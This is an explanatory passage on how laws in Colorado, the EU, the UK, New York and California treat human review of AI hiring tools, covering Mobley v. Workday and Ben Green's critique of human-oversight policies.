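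Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. As passed, it covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in hiring and other important decisions, including those that assisted a person and could alter the outcome. It gave people a right to appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which gave them another session to revise it. Employers therefore need to check which version and date apply instead of relying on summaries of the 2024 law.

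### *Mobley v. Workday*

American discrimination law applies to hiring decisions whether or not an employer uses AI. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether a vendor of hiring software can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

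Workday argued that its customers, not Workday, make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

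The two rulings show that a vendor cannot end such a case at the start by pointing out that employers make the final decision, but neither decided whether the software discriminated. How closely recruiters followed the recommendations could still matter at trial, since Workday could argue that the employers' own choices caused any disparity.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

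Employers can now make significant automated decisions more freely than before, unless they use sensitive data such as health information. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the original decision, but the rest of data protection law and the Equality Act 2010 still apply.

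The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that for review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

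This rule comes closer than most of the others to testing how reviewers behave. Routine agreement is a reasonable warning sign, but it is not conclusive, because recruiters may also agree with a good tool after careful reading.

### Does a reviewer reduce the duties on the tool?

| Rule | Does a reviewer reduce the duties? | Must anyone show that review works? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, unless the tool's task is minor | The provider must make effective oversight possible and the employer must assign competent people, but nobody has to measure their decisions |
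| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the person does not draw strongly on the score | The employer may have to justify its claim that a person decides |
| New York City | Yes, if the tool does not dominate the decision | No |
| California civil rights rules | No | No, but testing for bias can count as evidence |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes, if the reviewer analyses the output and can change the decision | The business must meet these conditions, with no required accuracy |
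| UK data protection law | Yes, if involvement is meaningful | The employer should be able to show genuine assessment, with no required accuracy |

If the law reduces an employer's duties when a person reviews the tool's output, the employer can save money by appointing a reviewer, even if the review doesn't improve decisions. The GDPR, the UK rules and California's privacy rules are meant to prevent this by taking into account how the reviewer reaches a decision. But a recruiter can read every file, consider other factors and still miss most of the tool's errors, as many people did in experiments. The AI Act avoids this incentive because its requirements for the tool still apply when a person reviews the output.

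### Should the law require human review?

One argument for mandatory review is accountability, since a rejected applicant can ask a person for reasons and the employer cannot blame everything on software. The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation from the organisation using a high-risk system, which an employer can give more easily if somebody understood the decision.

Review also gives applicants someone to appeal to. A tool may mark down an applicant for a career gap, whereas a recruiter can ask about it and learn that the applicant was caring for a parent. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, who had information that the risk score lacked, resisted many of its mistakes.

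In 2022, Ben Green, who also co-wrote the experiment on risk scores for Black and white defendants, made an influential case against relying on such rules. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The policies could then do harm by making flawed tools seem safe enough to use and by letting officials and vendors shift the blame for a bad tool to the person who failed to correct it.

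This criticism applies most strongly where having a reviewer removes other legal duties, as it can in New York. It applies less to the AI Act, which requires human oversight but also sets rules on data, accuracy and risk management. Even under the Act, a buyer might accept a weaker tool because a recruiter will check its output.

Supporters of mandatory review can reply that employers would still use the flawed tool without a reviewer. An imperfect check still catches some errors, and the experiments do not show that recruiters always follow bad advice. The reply is weaker if reviewers add their own bias, or if employers choose a worse tool because they expect people to correct its errors.

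Alternatively, a law could require human review only on appeal. The reviewer would then have a specific objection to examine, which might encourage closer reading. Appeals can help individuals, but they are a poor substitute for checking the tool, because rejected applicants often do not know that software made a mistake. If a tool wrongly rejected 100 people, 10 appealed and reviewers reversed half of those rejections, 95 would remain rejected.

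Green proposed that before a democratic body approves an agency's use of an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that its human oversight works. Private employers have no such body to approve their hiring tools, but a regulator could still require the evidence. Small companies would struggle to collect enough cases, so it might be fairer to make vendors test human review across many clients and have each employer show that its recruiters work under similar conditions. An employer that gave its recruiters half the time used in the vendor's tests could not rely on the results.
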